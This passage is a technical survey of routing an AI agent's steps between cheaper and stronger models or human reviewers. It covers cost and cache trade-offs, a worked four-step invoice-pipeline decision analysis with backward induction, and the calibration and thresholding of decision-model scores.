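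A router can predict the final result for each model it might call next, instead of judging individual steps. In *MTRouter*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained such an outcome estimator for a pool of six models. It takes numerical summaries of the run so far and of a candidate model, and predicts the final score minus penalties for errors from that point on. At each step, the router calls the model with the highest prediction. The training data included runs in which the model was picked at random at each step, which showed how different models performed in similar situations. Collecting about 30,000 training runs cost roughly $1,620.

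On ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments, MTRouter scored 53.8 points, compared with 48.4 for GPT-5 alone, and cost 58.7% less. On Humanity's Last Exam, it cost 43.4% less than GPT-5 at about the same accuracy (26.0% against 25.1%). MTRouter saves money because it often predicts that a cheaper model will do at least as well, even though it doesn't subtract a model's price when it compares predictions.

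MTRouter also switched less often than Router-R1, an earlier router built on a language model. Successful ScienceWorld runs had about 5 switches with MTRouter and about 20 with Router-R1. After an error on ScienceWorld, MTRouter kept the same model 90% of the time, compared with 38% for Router-R1, and its next step was more often free of errors. The two routers faced different situations, so this doesn't prove that keeping the same model caused the recoveries, but it fits the earlier finding that agents correct many of their own mistakes.

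### Restarting with the stronger model

A router can also use a cheap model's first few steps to estimate how hard a task is. Son, Yoon and colleagues (2026) note in *SWE-Router* that two software issues with similar descriptions may need very different work. One may require correcting a typo, and the other redesigning several modules. Their router lets the cheap model explore, usually for three turns, where a turn is one action and its result. A value model then uses the issue and these turns to predict whether the cheap model will eventually succeed. If the prediction is above a threshold, the cheap model continues. Otherwise, the stronger model starts again from the original description.

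The stronger model restarts the task without seeing the exploratory turns. Son and colleagues chose a restart partly because reading a weaker model's reasoning can bias the stronger one towards the same mistakes. Training a router for continued runs would also require many expensive runs in which the stronger model takes over partway. A restart wastes little money because the weaker models are much cheaper to run. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, a complete run cost about 3 cents with GPT-5-mini, 5 cents with DeepSeek-V3.2 and 78 cents with Gemini 3 Pro, the stronger model in both pairs.

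The paper includes a theorem that more information can't hurt an optimal router. Let U₁ and U₂ be the value of using the cheap and the stronger model, counting success and subtracting cost. If the router sees information Z, the best it can achieve on average is

V(Z) = E[max(E[U₁ | Z], E[U₂ | Z])],

where E means an average. The theorem states that V is at least as high when Z includes the exploratory turns as when it contains only the description. An optimal router could always ignore the turns, so it can't do worse by seeing them. It does strictly better if the turns sometimes change which model is the better choice.

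Suppose that half the issues with a given description are typos and the other half need a redesign. The cheap model fixes 90% of the typos and 10% of the redesigns. The stronger model fixes 80% of both but costs an extra 0.20, on a scale where a fixed issue is worth 1. Based on the description alone, the expected value is 0.50 for the cheap model and 0.60 for the stronger one, so the router always uses the stronger one. If exploration reveals the type of issue, the router can use the cheap model for typos (0.90) and the stronger one for redesigns (0.60), which raises the average to 0.75.

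The theorem doesn't count the cost of exploring, which is wasted whenever the router restarts. It also doesn't account for a value model that has learned to make poor predictions from the turns. Both limits matter in practice, so the case for exploring depends on the experiments.

The researchers measured routing by plotting the share of issues fixed against cost at every threshold and taking the area under the curve. They rescaled both axes so that the cheap model alone sits at 0 and the stronger model alone at 1. A random mix of the two models would give a straight line between these points, with an area of 0.5. The table shows results on 100 SWE-bench Verified issues held out of training.

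| Information and method | GPT-5-mini: AUROC | GPT-5-mini: routing score | DeepSeek-V3.2: AUROC | DeepSeek-V3.2: routing score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description, logistic regression | 0.527 | 0.565 | 0.477 | 0.476 |
| Description, value model | 0.613 | 0.549 | 0.620 | 0.627 |
| Three turns, value model | 0.586 | 0.694 | 0.603 | 0.750 |

Using three turns of the run raised the routing score by at least 12 points over the best method that used only the description. Routing improved even though AUROC, which measures how well the method predicts the cheap model's success, fell slightly. AUROC treats all the cheap model's failures alike, but switching helps only when the stronger model would succeed where the cheap one fails. The value model does not estimate the stronger model's chance of success, so it may have identified these cases partly by luck.

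The test set has only 100 issues, so the result could well be due to chance. On the full benchmark, DeepSeek-V3.2 fixed 62.4% of the issues and Gemini 3 Pro fixed 70.4%. If the test issues are similar, the gap is about eight issues, and one more fixed issue at every threshold would raise the routing score by about 12 points. With both cheap models, one exploratory turn also scored slightly higher than three, which is surprising if the benefit comes from what the agent discovers in the code. On SWE-Smith, a set of artificial bugs, exploring lowered the score for GPT-5-mini from 0.626 to 0.547.

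### A production rule for permanent switches

NVIDIA's *Escalation-Router Routing* describes how Switchyard, the company's software for routing requests between models, switches to a stronger model without ending the run. Every conversation starts on a weak model. From the third turn on, a critic checks for repeated errors, loops, drift and premature claims of success. It reads the system prompt, the first user message and up to 14 recent messages, each cut to 300 characters by default. If the critic calls for a switch, the strong model takes over for the rest of the conversation and the critic stops checking.

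Waiting until the third turn is consistent with Vasudev and colleagues' advice against intervening in the first two steps. Making the switch permanent avoids repeated changes of model, but a false alarm then means paying for the strong model for the rest of the run. If the critic wrongly called for a switch on 2% of turns, independently, it would move 45% of healthy runs to the strong model over 30 checks. Designers can require two calls in a row instead of the default one, which would reduce this to about 1%. The real reduction would be smaller, because consecutive checks see mostly the same messages and tend to repeat the same mistake.

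If the critic times out, returns an error or gives an unreadable answer, Switchyard stays with the weak model for that turn. This limits spending, because a short critic outage could otherwise move every active conversation permanently to the expensive model. An occasional failure also does little harm when a problem lasts several turns, since the critic can catch the problem at the next check.

The default is more dangerous when the critic fails every time. NVIDIA warns that this can happen if the critic's output limit is too low. A critic that reasons before answering may then run out of tokens before it gives a verdict. The agent keeps working, but no conversation switches to the stronger model, and the pipeline performs like the weak model alone. Switchyard records the critic's errors, so a designer can set an alarm on the error rate.

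Whether the weak model is the right default depends on its average success rate. A failed check provides no new information about the run, so the router should use data from similar runs and apply the usual cost threshold. If the weak model succeeds 95% of the time and errors do little harm, continuing with it makes sense. R2V-Agent's small model succeeded only 65% of the time on the household tasks, so the same default would cause too many failures there. Before a payment or a command that deletes files, the safer default is to pause and ask a person, whichever model is running.

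Switchyard can also lose the permanent switch. It normally stores the switch in the memory of one server process, so if another process takes over, the conversation returns to the weak model without warning. Designers can prevent this with a shared store. The documentation advises against the method for single requests, for work where the critic's delay matters, and for loops with more messages than the critic can see.

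### The cost of rereading the context

An agent sends the whole conversation to the model at every step. Mane cites billing data in which this input accounts for about 85% of the cost of a typical agent session. Providers therefore cache the text a model has already processed and charge much less when the next request starts with the same text. Each cache works for only one model, so a model that joins partway through has to process the whole conversation from the beginning.

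*TwinRouterBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists Claude Opus 4.6's prices per million tokens: $6.25 to read and store new text, $0.50 to reread stored text and $25 to write output. In one of the paper's runs, cheaper models handled the first eight steps and a top-tier model took the ninth, with 4,921 tokens of input. That step cost 3.7 cents. It would have cost 1.0 cent if the same model had been working from the start, because the model could have reread stored text instead of reading it as new. The routed run was still 40% cheaper overall, but this step made up almost two thirds of its cost.

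The penalty grows with the length of the conversation. At 100,000 tokens, reading everything afresh costs 57.5 cents more than reading it from the cache. This affects the choice between using the strong model for single steps and handing the run over to it. Suppose a run has 40 steps, each adding 1,000 tokens to the conversation, and the strong model writes 250 tokens whenever it acts. The strong model then costs the following at the prices above, leaving out the cheap model's cost.

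| Steps taken by the strong model | Input | Output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 40 | $0.64 | $0.25 | $0.89 |
| The last 10 | $0.41 | $0.06 | $0.47 |
| Every fourth step, cache kept | $0.34 | $0.06 | $0.40 |
| Every fourth step, cache lost each time | $1.38 | $0.06 | $1.44 |

Using the stronger model for a quarter of the steps can therefore cost more than using it for all of them, depending on whether its cache lasts from one call to the next. The benchmark assumes that cached text expires after five minutes, and an agent that compiles a large program or runs a long test suite could easily take longer than that between calls. R2V-Agent's cost formula assigns the same cost to every call to the stronger model, whether or not the text is still cached.

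Kapoor and colleagues count only the tokens the stronger model writes. They argue that a firm running its own models can have the stronger one read the small one's output as it is produced, so a switch causes almost no delay. They estimate that reading a token takes 10% to 15% as much computation as writing one, and that counting this would raise their figures by 20%. The increase could be larger when the stronger model writes little. If it writes 20% of a solution and reads the other 80% once, and reading a token takes 15% as much computation as writing one, the reading adds 0.12 to the 0.20, an increase of 60%.

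A designer can reduce the cost of a switch by passing less text to the new model. *The Handoff Tax* (2026) compares ways of doing this on SWE-bench Verified, for switches to a stronger model and to a weaker one. The new model always gets the edited files, either alone or with the full history, a summary by the old model, or a summary it writes itself from the history. The study also compares these options with abandoning the run and starting afresh. If the new model writes the summary, it must still read the full history once, but later steps are cheaper. If the old model writes it, the new model avoids that reading, but the summary may not reveal that the old model misunderstood something.

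### Measuring a router one step at a time

TwinRouterBench tests whether a cheap model's choice at one step will spoil a later step, which benchmarks for single-question routers don't measure. It contains 970 steps from 520 tasks, including coding, tool use, answering questions from documents and summarizing meetings. For each step, the router receives everything the agent had seen and chooses one of four price tiers. The correct label is the cheapest tier that is good enough.

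To find the labels, the researchers started from runs in which a strong model had succeeded. They replaced the model at one step with a cheaper one, let the strong model finish the run, and accepted the change if the run still succeeded without extra steps. They kept the accepted changes as they moved on to the next step. This method may miss some cheaper combinations of tiers, but testing every combination would take far too many runs. Reviewers checked 64 of the labels by hand and found one that was too high.

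The cheapest tier was enough for 689 of the 970 steps. Coding was much harder, and 168 of its 336 steps needed the most expensive tier. Across all the tasks, about half of the steps that searched for files or code needed one of the top two tiers, so a cheap model can't always handle exploration. SWE-Router avoids some of this risk because the stronger model doesn't build on the cheap model's exploration.

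Small error rates compound here too, because the benchmark counts a run as passed only if the router picks a good enough tier at every step. One rule-based router picked a good enough tier on 81% of all steps but failed 38 of the 40 coding runs. When Yang and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 to choose the tiers, it recognized only 7 of the 147 coding steps that needed the top tier, and all 40 coding runs failed. They tried only one prompt, so a better one might help.

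A second part of the benchmark lets routers control live runs and measures the actual cost, including cache costs. The table shows the results on 100 software issues.

| Router | Issues fixed | Cost of model calls |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 at every step | 74 | $54.73 |
| UncommonRoute, fixed rules | 73 | $172.56 |
| UncommonRoute, trained on the benchmark's labels | 75 | $25.66 |

The trained router cut costs by 53% with a similar success rate. It is a logistic regression on the latest request and a few facts about the conversation, so good labels may matter more than a complex model. The fixed-rule version cost three times as much as no routing. Repeated cache losses could explain part of that, though the paper doesn't separate them from other costs.

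The 100 issues come from two projects, Django and Astropy, and are not a random sample. The maker of UncommonRoute publishes the benchmark's code and has an interest in the result. Every labelled run began as a success by a strong model, so a router trained on the labels can learn when a cheap model is good enough, but not when the strong model will also fail and the step should go to a person.

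## A worked example: routing a four-step invoice pipeline

Suppose an agent handles a firm's supplier invoices in four steps. It extracts the supplier, amounts and order number from each invoice, matches the invoice to a purchase order, chooses an accounting code and prepares the payment. The router evaluates each step before the next one starts, and the payment before any money leaves the account.

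All figures here are illustrative. A run is worth 100 if every step is correct and 0 otherwise. Switching to a stronger model costs 2 and gets the step right 96% of the time. Escalating to a person costs 5 and gets it right 98% of the time. Each later step succeeds 95% of the time, independently of the others, and none repairs an earlier error.

### The value of one correct step

After the extraction, three steps remain, and they all succeed with probability 0.95³ = 0.857. A correct extraction is therefore worth 85.7, not 100. If p is the estimated chance that the extraction is right, the three options are worth

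- accept: 85.7p
- switch: 85.7 × 0.96 − 2 = 80.3
- escalate: 85.7 × 0.98 − 5 = 79.0.

Switching is better than accepting when p is below 0.937, and escalating is better than accepting when p is below 0.922. Both thresholds come from the one-step threshold rule with a loss of 85.7. Since switching is also better than escalating, the router uses the stronger model for every extraction with p below 0.937 and never escalates to a person.

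No steps remain after the last one that could fail. If the first three steps are certainly right, a correct payment is worth the full 100 and the thresholds are 0.94 and 0.93. But if the router accepted each of those steps with a 95% chance of being right, there is only a 0.857 chance that all three are right, and the thresholds are the same as at the first step.

### Changing one assumption at a time

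The table shows how the decision at the first step depends on the assumptions.

| Change | Accept at or above | Better backup |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.937 | Stronger model |
| Stronger model right on only 85% of flagged steps | 0.922 | Person |
| Estimates 0.05 too high | True rate of 0.887 | Stronger model |
| Wrong payment costs 400 | 0.968 | Person |

The 85% is realistic because models tend to fail on the same inputs, such as smudged invoices.

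If its estimates are 0.05 too high, the router accepts an extraction whose true chance of being right is 0.89. Accepting it is worth 76.3, which is 4 less than switching.

If a wrong payment costs 400, the difference between a right and a wrong run is 500, and a correct extraction is worth 429. The person's extra two percentage points of accuracy are then worth 8.6 instead of 1.7, which more than covers the extra cost of 3. This assumes that every error leads to a wrong payment, but some errors in the accounting code would only inconvenience the accountants.

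A limit on people's time matters only when the router would send them steps, so take the case where the stronger model is right on 85% of flagged steps. Suppose 80% of steps have an estimate of 0.99, 10% have 0.88 and 10% have 0.70, which averages 0.95. The router would escalate both lower groups, but people can take only a tenth of the steps. Compared with the next best option, escalating gains 8.1 for a step rated 0.70 and 3.6 for one rated 0.88, so people should take the steps rated 0.70. The router will make that choice if any price between 3.6 and 8.1 is added to the cost of a review. At an added price of 4, for example, the threshold falls to 0.875 and the router accepts the steps rated 0.88.

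The cost of a review changes during the day with the length of the queue. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard et al., 2026) derives a rule in which the cost of asking an expert includes the delay to everything else in the queue. Suppose each waiting invoice costs 0.5 per period and a reviewer finishes an invoice in half of the periods. If later arrivals are ignored, the formula adds 1 to the cost of a review when the queue is empty and 5 when four invoices are waiting. The escalation threshold at the first step is then 0.910 with an empty queue and 0.863 with four invoices waiting.

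*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) points out that a limit on human work has to apply to each batch or day. Limiting review to a tenth of the month's steps doesn't help if those steps all arrive on the same day. The reviewers' 98% accuracy may also fall as they tire, which *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models by making a person's accuracy depend on the work already done.

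### Adding a check and a retry

The pipeline can check whether an invoice's subtotal plus tax equals its total. Suppose this check is free and flags 60% of wrong extractions and 5% of right ones. If an extraction has an estimated 0.88 chance of being right, passing the check raises that chance to 0.946, and failing lowers it to 0.38. The router should accept the extraction if it passes and switch if it fails. This policy has an average value of 81.0, compared with 80.3 for always switching without the check and 75.4 for always accepting.

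The router could also retry after a failed check. Suppose a retry costs 0.5, repairs half of the wrong extractions and spoils a fifth of the right ones. The retry formula used earlier combines rates like these into a single success rate, but here the router can also check the new answer before deciding whether to switch. Even a new answer that passes is right only 79% of the time, which is below the threshold, so the router would have to switch anyway and the retry would be wasted.

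If the check caught 95% of wrong extractions, a new answer that passed would be right 96% of the time, and the router could accept it. After a failed check, retrying first would then be worth 81.1, compared with 80.3 for switching immediately. Whether to retry therefore depends heavily on how likely a passing answer is to be right.

These figures are based on the assumption that all errors are equally easy to catch. In practice, checking the sum would catch most misread amounts but no misread supplier names. *MADP* (Gosmar and Zenezini, 2026) describes a real invoice system that raises its confidence in the checked fields to near certainty when such checks pass. That is reasonable for the amounts, but the designer shouldn't extend that confidence to the rest of the invoice.

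### Backward induction

So far we have assumed a fixed success rate for the later steps, but the router will route those steps too. Backward induction accounts for this by solving the last step and then working back to the first.

Let r be the chance that everything so far is right, and let Vₜ(r) be the best expected value from step t onwards. After the fourth step, V₅(r) = 100r. For each earlier step, Vₜ(r) is the average, over the estimates p that the step may receive, of the largest of

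- accept: Vₜ₊₁(rp)
- switch: Vₜ₊₁(0.96r) − 2
- escalate: Vₜ₊₁(0.98r) − 5.

This case keeps the same mix of estimates, 0.99, 0.88 and 0.70, but returns to a stronger model that is right 96% of the time. At the last step with r = 1, the router accepts steps rated 0.99, which are worth 99, and switches to the stronger model for the rest, which are then worth 94. The average is 98. For the other values of r that matter here, the average is 98.4r − 0.4. Substituting this into the formula for the third step and working back to the first gives V₁(1) = 92.2. The router switches on every step rated 0.88 or 0.70, wherever it comes in the run.

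| Policy | Correct runs | Cost per invoice | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every step | 81.5% | 0 | 81.5 |
| Switch on every step | 84.9% | 8.0 | 76.9 |
| Escalate every step | 92.2% | 20.0 | 72.2 |
| Switch on steps rated 0.88 or 0.70 | 93.8% | 1.6 | 92.2 |
| Escalate steps rated 0.88 or 0.70 | 95.3% | 4.0 | 91.3 |

Escalating only the doubtful steps produces more correct runs than escalating every step, because the cheap model is more accurate than the person on the steps rated 0.99. The gain over accepting every step comes entirely from discrimination, the router's ability to rate steps that are more likely to fail lower than the others, since a router that rated every step 0.95 would accept them all.

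Routing the later steps well also makes a correct first step more valuable. A correct extraction is now worth 95.3 more than a wrong one, so the threshold for switching rises from 0.937 to 0.939. A designer could reasonably use fixed success rates for the later steps here because the change is too small to matter, though it would matter more in a long pipeline.

If steps depend on one another, the router must track whatever links them, such as a poor scan, as well as r. Backward induction also requires knowing what the later steps are. *ProgRouter* (2026) points out that an open-ended agent's future steps and their difficulty are unknown in advance. A designer can instead train a policy on past runs. *Policy-Guided Stepwise Model Routing for Cost-Effective Reasoning* (2026) does this for reasoning steps, and adjusts the thresholds during training to reach an accuracy the user chooses.

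### What the designer has to measure

To use the calculation, a designer needs the following for each step:

- how often the step is right at each level of the estimate, when its input is right
- how often each backup is right on the steps the router would send it
- what a backup costs, including waiting
- what a wrong run costs, and how often a later step catches the error.

An error in the second item often reduces the payoff most. If the designer believes the stronger model is right on 96% of the doubtful steps but it is right on only 85%, the switching policy earns 84.0, while escalating those steps would have earned 91.3.

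Gosmar and Zenezini's system shows how hard it is to estimate even the cost of human review. It sends an invoice to a human reviewer if a check fails or if confidence is below a threshold, typically between 80% and 90%. If the reviewer is right 98% of the time and the confidence scores are calibrated, a threshold of 85% is optimal only when a review costs 13% of the loss from an error. On 100 test documents, the system was 92.5% accurate with automatic checks alone and 98.5% accurate with human corrections.

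A review takes about 45 seconds, compared with 120 seconds for processing an invoice by hand. The paper projects these results to a firm with 100,000 invoices a year, of which people review 15%. At 45 seconds each, the reviews would take about 190 hours a year, but the paper budgets five full-time employees for them, or roughly 35 minutes per review. It doesn't explain the difference. A designer would estimate the cost of a review to be almost 50 times higher using the second figure than using the first.

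*Invoice Information Extraction* (2025) lists measures for whole invoices, including the shares processed without a person, reviewed by people and wrongly approved by the system. In the invented pipeline, the router accepts 80% of steps, but only 41% of invoices pass all four steps without a backup. A manager who heard only the 80% figure would expect far fewer interruptions. About 4% of the invoices that pass without a backup contain an error.

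### Setting a threshold with a decision model

Many designers now get their estimates from a decision model, which gives a probability for each of a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. *Decision Models in Hugging Face* (Gosthipaty and Lysandre, 2026) gives the example of a customer who was charged twice, where the questions are which team should handle the message, how urgent it is and whether the customer wants a refund. The company TypeSafe released the decision model Jev in September 2026, and OpenAI made a similar service generally available in October (*Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API*, 2026).

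These models are cheap enough to score every step. In *Calibrated Decisions at Scale*, Rafe and Das (2026) used Jev to answer 27 questions about each of 195,857 police crash reports for about $30. For the invoice pipeline, a designer could ask one of these models whether the extracted fields agree with the document or whether the invoice belongs to the purchase order.

*How To Use Decision Models for Evals* (Husain and Saha, 2026) tested six decision models on 100 records of an apartment-leasing agent's work. Each model estimated the probability that a record contained a failure. The services flag a failure at 0.50 by default, which can miss failures even when a model separates them perfectly from successes. In Husain and Saha's example, a model scores every failure 0.40 and every success 0.10, so the default threshold catches no failures.

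The default threshold of 50% would be just as bad for the invoices. It would let the router accept even the steps that fail 30% of the time, so the pipeline would earn no more than it would without a router. The router should instead switch when the chance of failure is above about 6%.

Husain and Saha chose thresholds that maximize F1, an average of precision (the share of flagged records that contain a failure) and recall (the share of failures that the model flags). For an automatic alert, they would also require at least 80% on both, which three of the six models could reach. They recommend five-fold cross-validation, in which the designer picks the threshold on four fifths of the labelled cases, tests it on the remaining fifth, and repeats this until every fifth has served as the test. A router should instead use the threshold that earns the most under the pipeline's own costs, which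 the designer can also choose by cross-validation.

Rafe and Das point out that a target error rate can be misleading when errors are rare. Accepting every invoice step keeps errors to 5% per step, so a designer who set a 5% target would see no need for a router.

Tuning a threshold also requires enough failures. Rafe and Das tuned a threshold for each of 16 questions on half of their labelled reports and tested it on the other half. On the ten questions where the chosen threshold was stable, no F1 score improved by as much as 0.05. The largest apparent gain was 0.42, on a question with only five positive cases, and they attribute it to noise. They treat any threshold tuned on fewer than 20 positive cases as unreliable. If 5% of steps fail, a designer would need to label about 400 steps to find 20 failures, unless they oversample the doubtful steps and reweight the results.

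Some labels may already exist in records, such as those of invoices that staff later corrected. Levin (2026), in *Jev-Style Decision Models in MySQL with vsql-ai*, advises checking that such a record is correct and that it applies to the same question the model is given. An invoice may still be wrong even if nobody disputed it.

### Recalibrating the scores

A tuned threshold works for only one set of costs. If the loss depends on the size of the payment, the threshold should vary between invoices, so the router needs calibrated probabilities.

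*Jev can't be calibrated* (Molas, 2026) argues that no vendor can supply calibrated probabilities for every customer, because calibration depends on the customer's data as well as the model. Suppose a model gives a particular high score to 60% of correct extractions and 10% of wrong ones. At a firm where 95% of extractions are correct, those with this score are correct 99% of the time. At a firm with poorer scans, where 70% are correct, the figure is 93%. With the costs used here, the first firm should accept these extractions and the second should switch.

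Tests of Jev found errors in different directions. *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages* (Islam, 2026) found that answers with a confidence between 0.6 and 0.7 were right only 44% of the time, while those at 1.0 were right 97.5% of the time. In *Beyond Ranking* (Jimmy Lin, 2026), which used Jev to judge search results, only 66% of the results scored above 0.9 in one test set were relevant. On the crash reports, by contrast, the high scores were slightly too low and the low ones too high.

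The usual correction is to fit two numbers, α and β, on labelled cases:

log(q/(1 − q)) = α + β·log(p/(1 − p)),

where p is the raw score and q the corrected probability. For the crash reports, α was −0.82 and β was 1.63, which turns a score of 0.9 into 0.94, 0.5 into 0.31 and 0.05 into 0.004. Subtracting a constant could not have made all three corrections. On reports that Rafe and Das had not used for fitting, the correction cut the calibration error from 0.023 to 0.007.

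A simple correction may need few labels. Islam fitted a single number on 50 labelled messages, which reduced the typical error on other messages from 0.092 to 0.059. Using 400 labels hardly reduced it further. No rescaling can correct the 6.2% of messages for which Jev gave the right answer a probability of exactly 0.

Rescaling also cannot repair a score that misses the error altogether. In *LangChain4j Decision Models*, Eisele (2026) asked a small local model whether a proposed refund of 1,900 cents matched a customer's request for 19 cents. The model scored the match 0.936, above his threshold of 0.90, so the program allowed the refund. Comparing the two amounts in ordinary code is a far better safeguard for the payment step than raising the threshold, although a higher threshold would have stopped this refund.

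### Rechecking after an update

A threshold can stop working when the model that produces the scores is replaced. ZeroEntropy, a software vendor, warns that retraining can shift a model's average score by 0.1 to 0.2 without changing how well it ranks cases. In the invoice pipeline, a rise of only 0.05 would have the same effect as the overestimate above. Updating the agent's own model matters just as much because it can change which extractions are wrong. Rafe and Das used a single fixed version of Jev and recorded the version the service reported on every call to catch any unannounced change.

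After an update, the designer can run the old and new models on the same labelled invoices, but small differences between their results may be due to chance. In *LLM regression testing*, Arnob (2026) ran one model ten times on the same 150 mathematics problems without changing anything, and its accuracy varied between 81.3% and 86.0%. In 22% of the pairs of runs, the scores differed by at least three points, which could easily be mistaken for a real change. Comparing the results problem by problem correctly showed no change in any pair.

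The router also needs new labels because the invoices change as suppliers come and go, but it normally gets labels only for the steps it escalates. Saketos and colleagues show that this can make an error permanent. If early results make a confidence level look safer than it is, the router accepts everything at that level and gets no labels that would correct the estimate. Their method uses a cautious lower estimate of accuracy, so the router escalates more often until it has enough labels.

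A simpler remedy is to have a person review a random sample of accepted steps. Reviewing 2% of them would cost about 0.3 per invoice here. If steps rated 0.99 are right 99% of the time, a sample of 100 of them has less than a 2% chance of containing four or more errors, so finding four would be a good reason to refit the scores.
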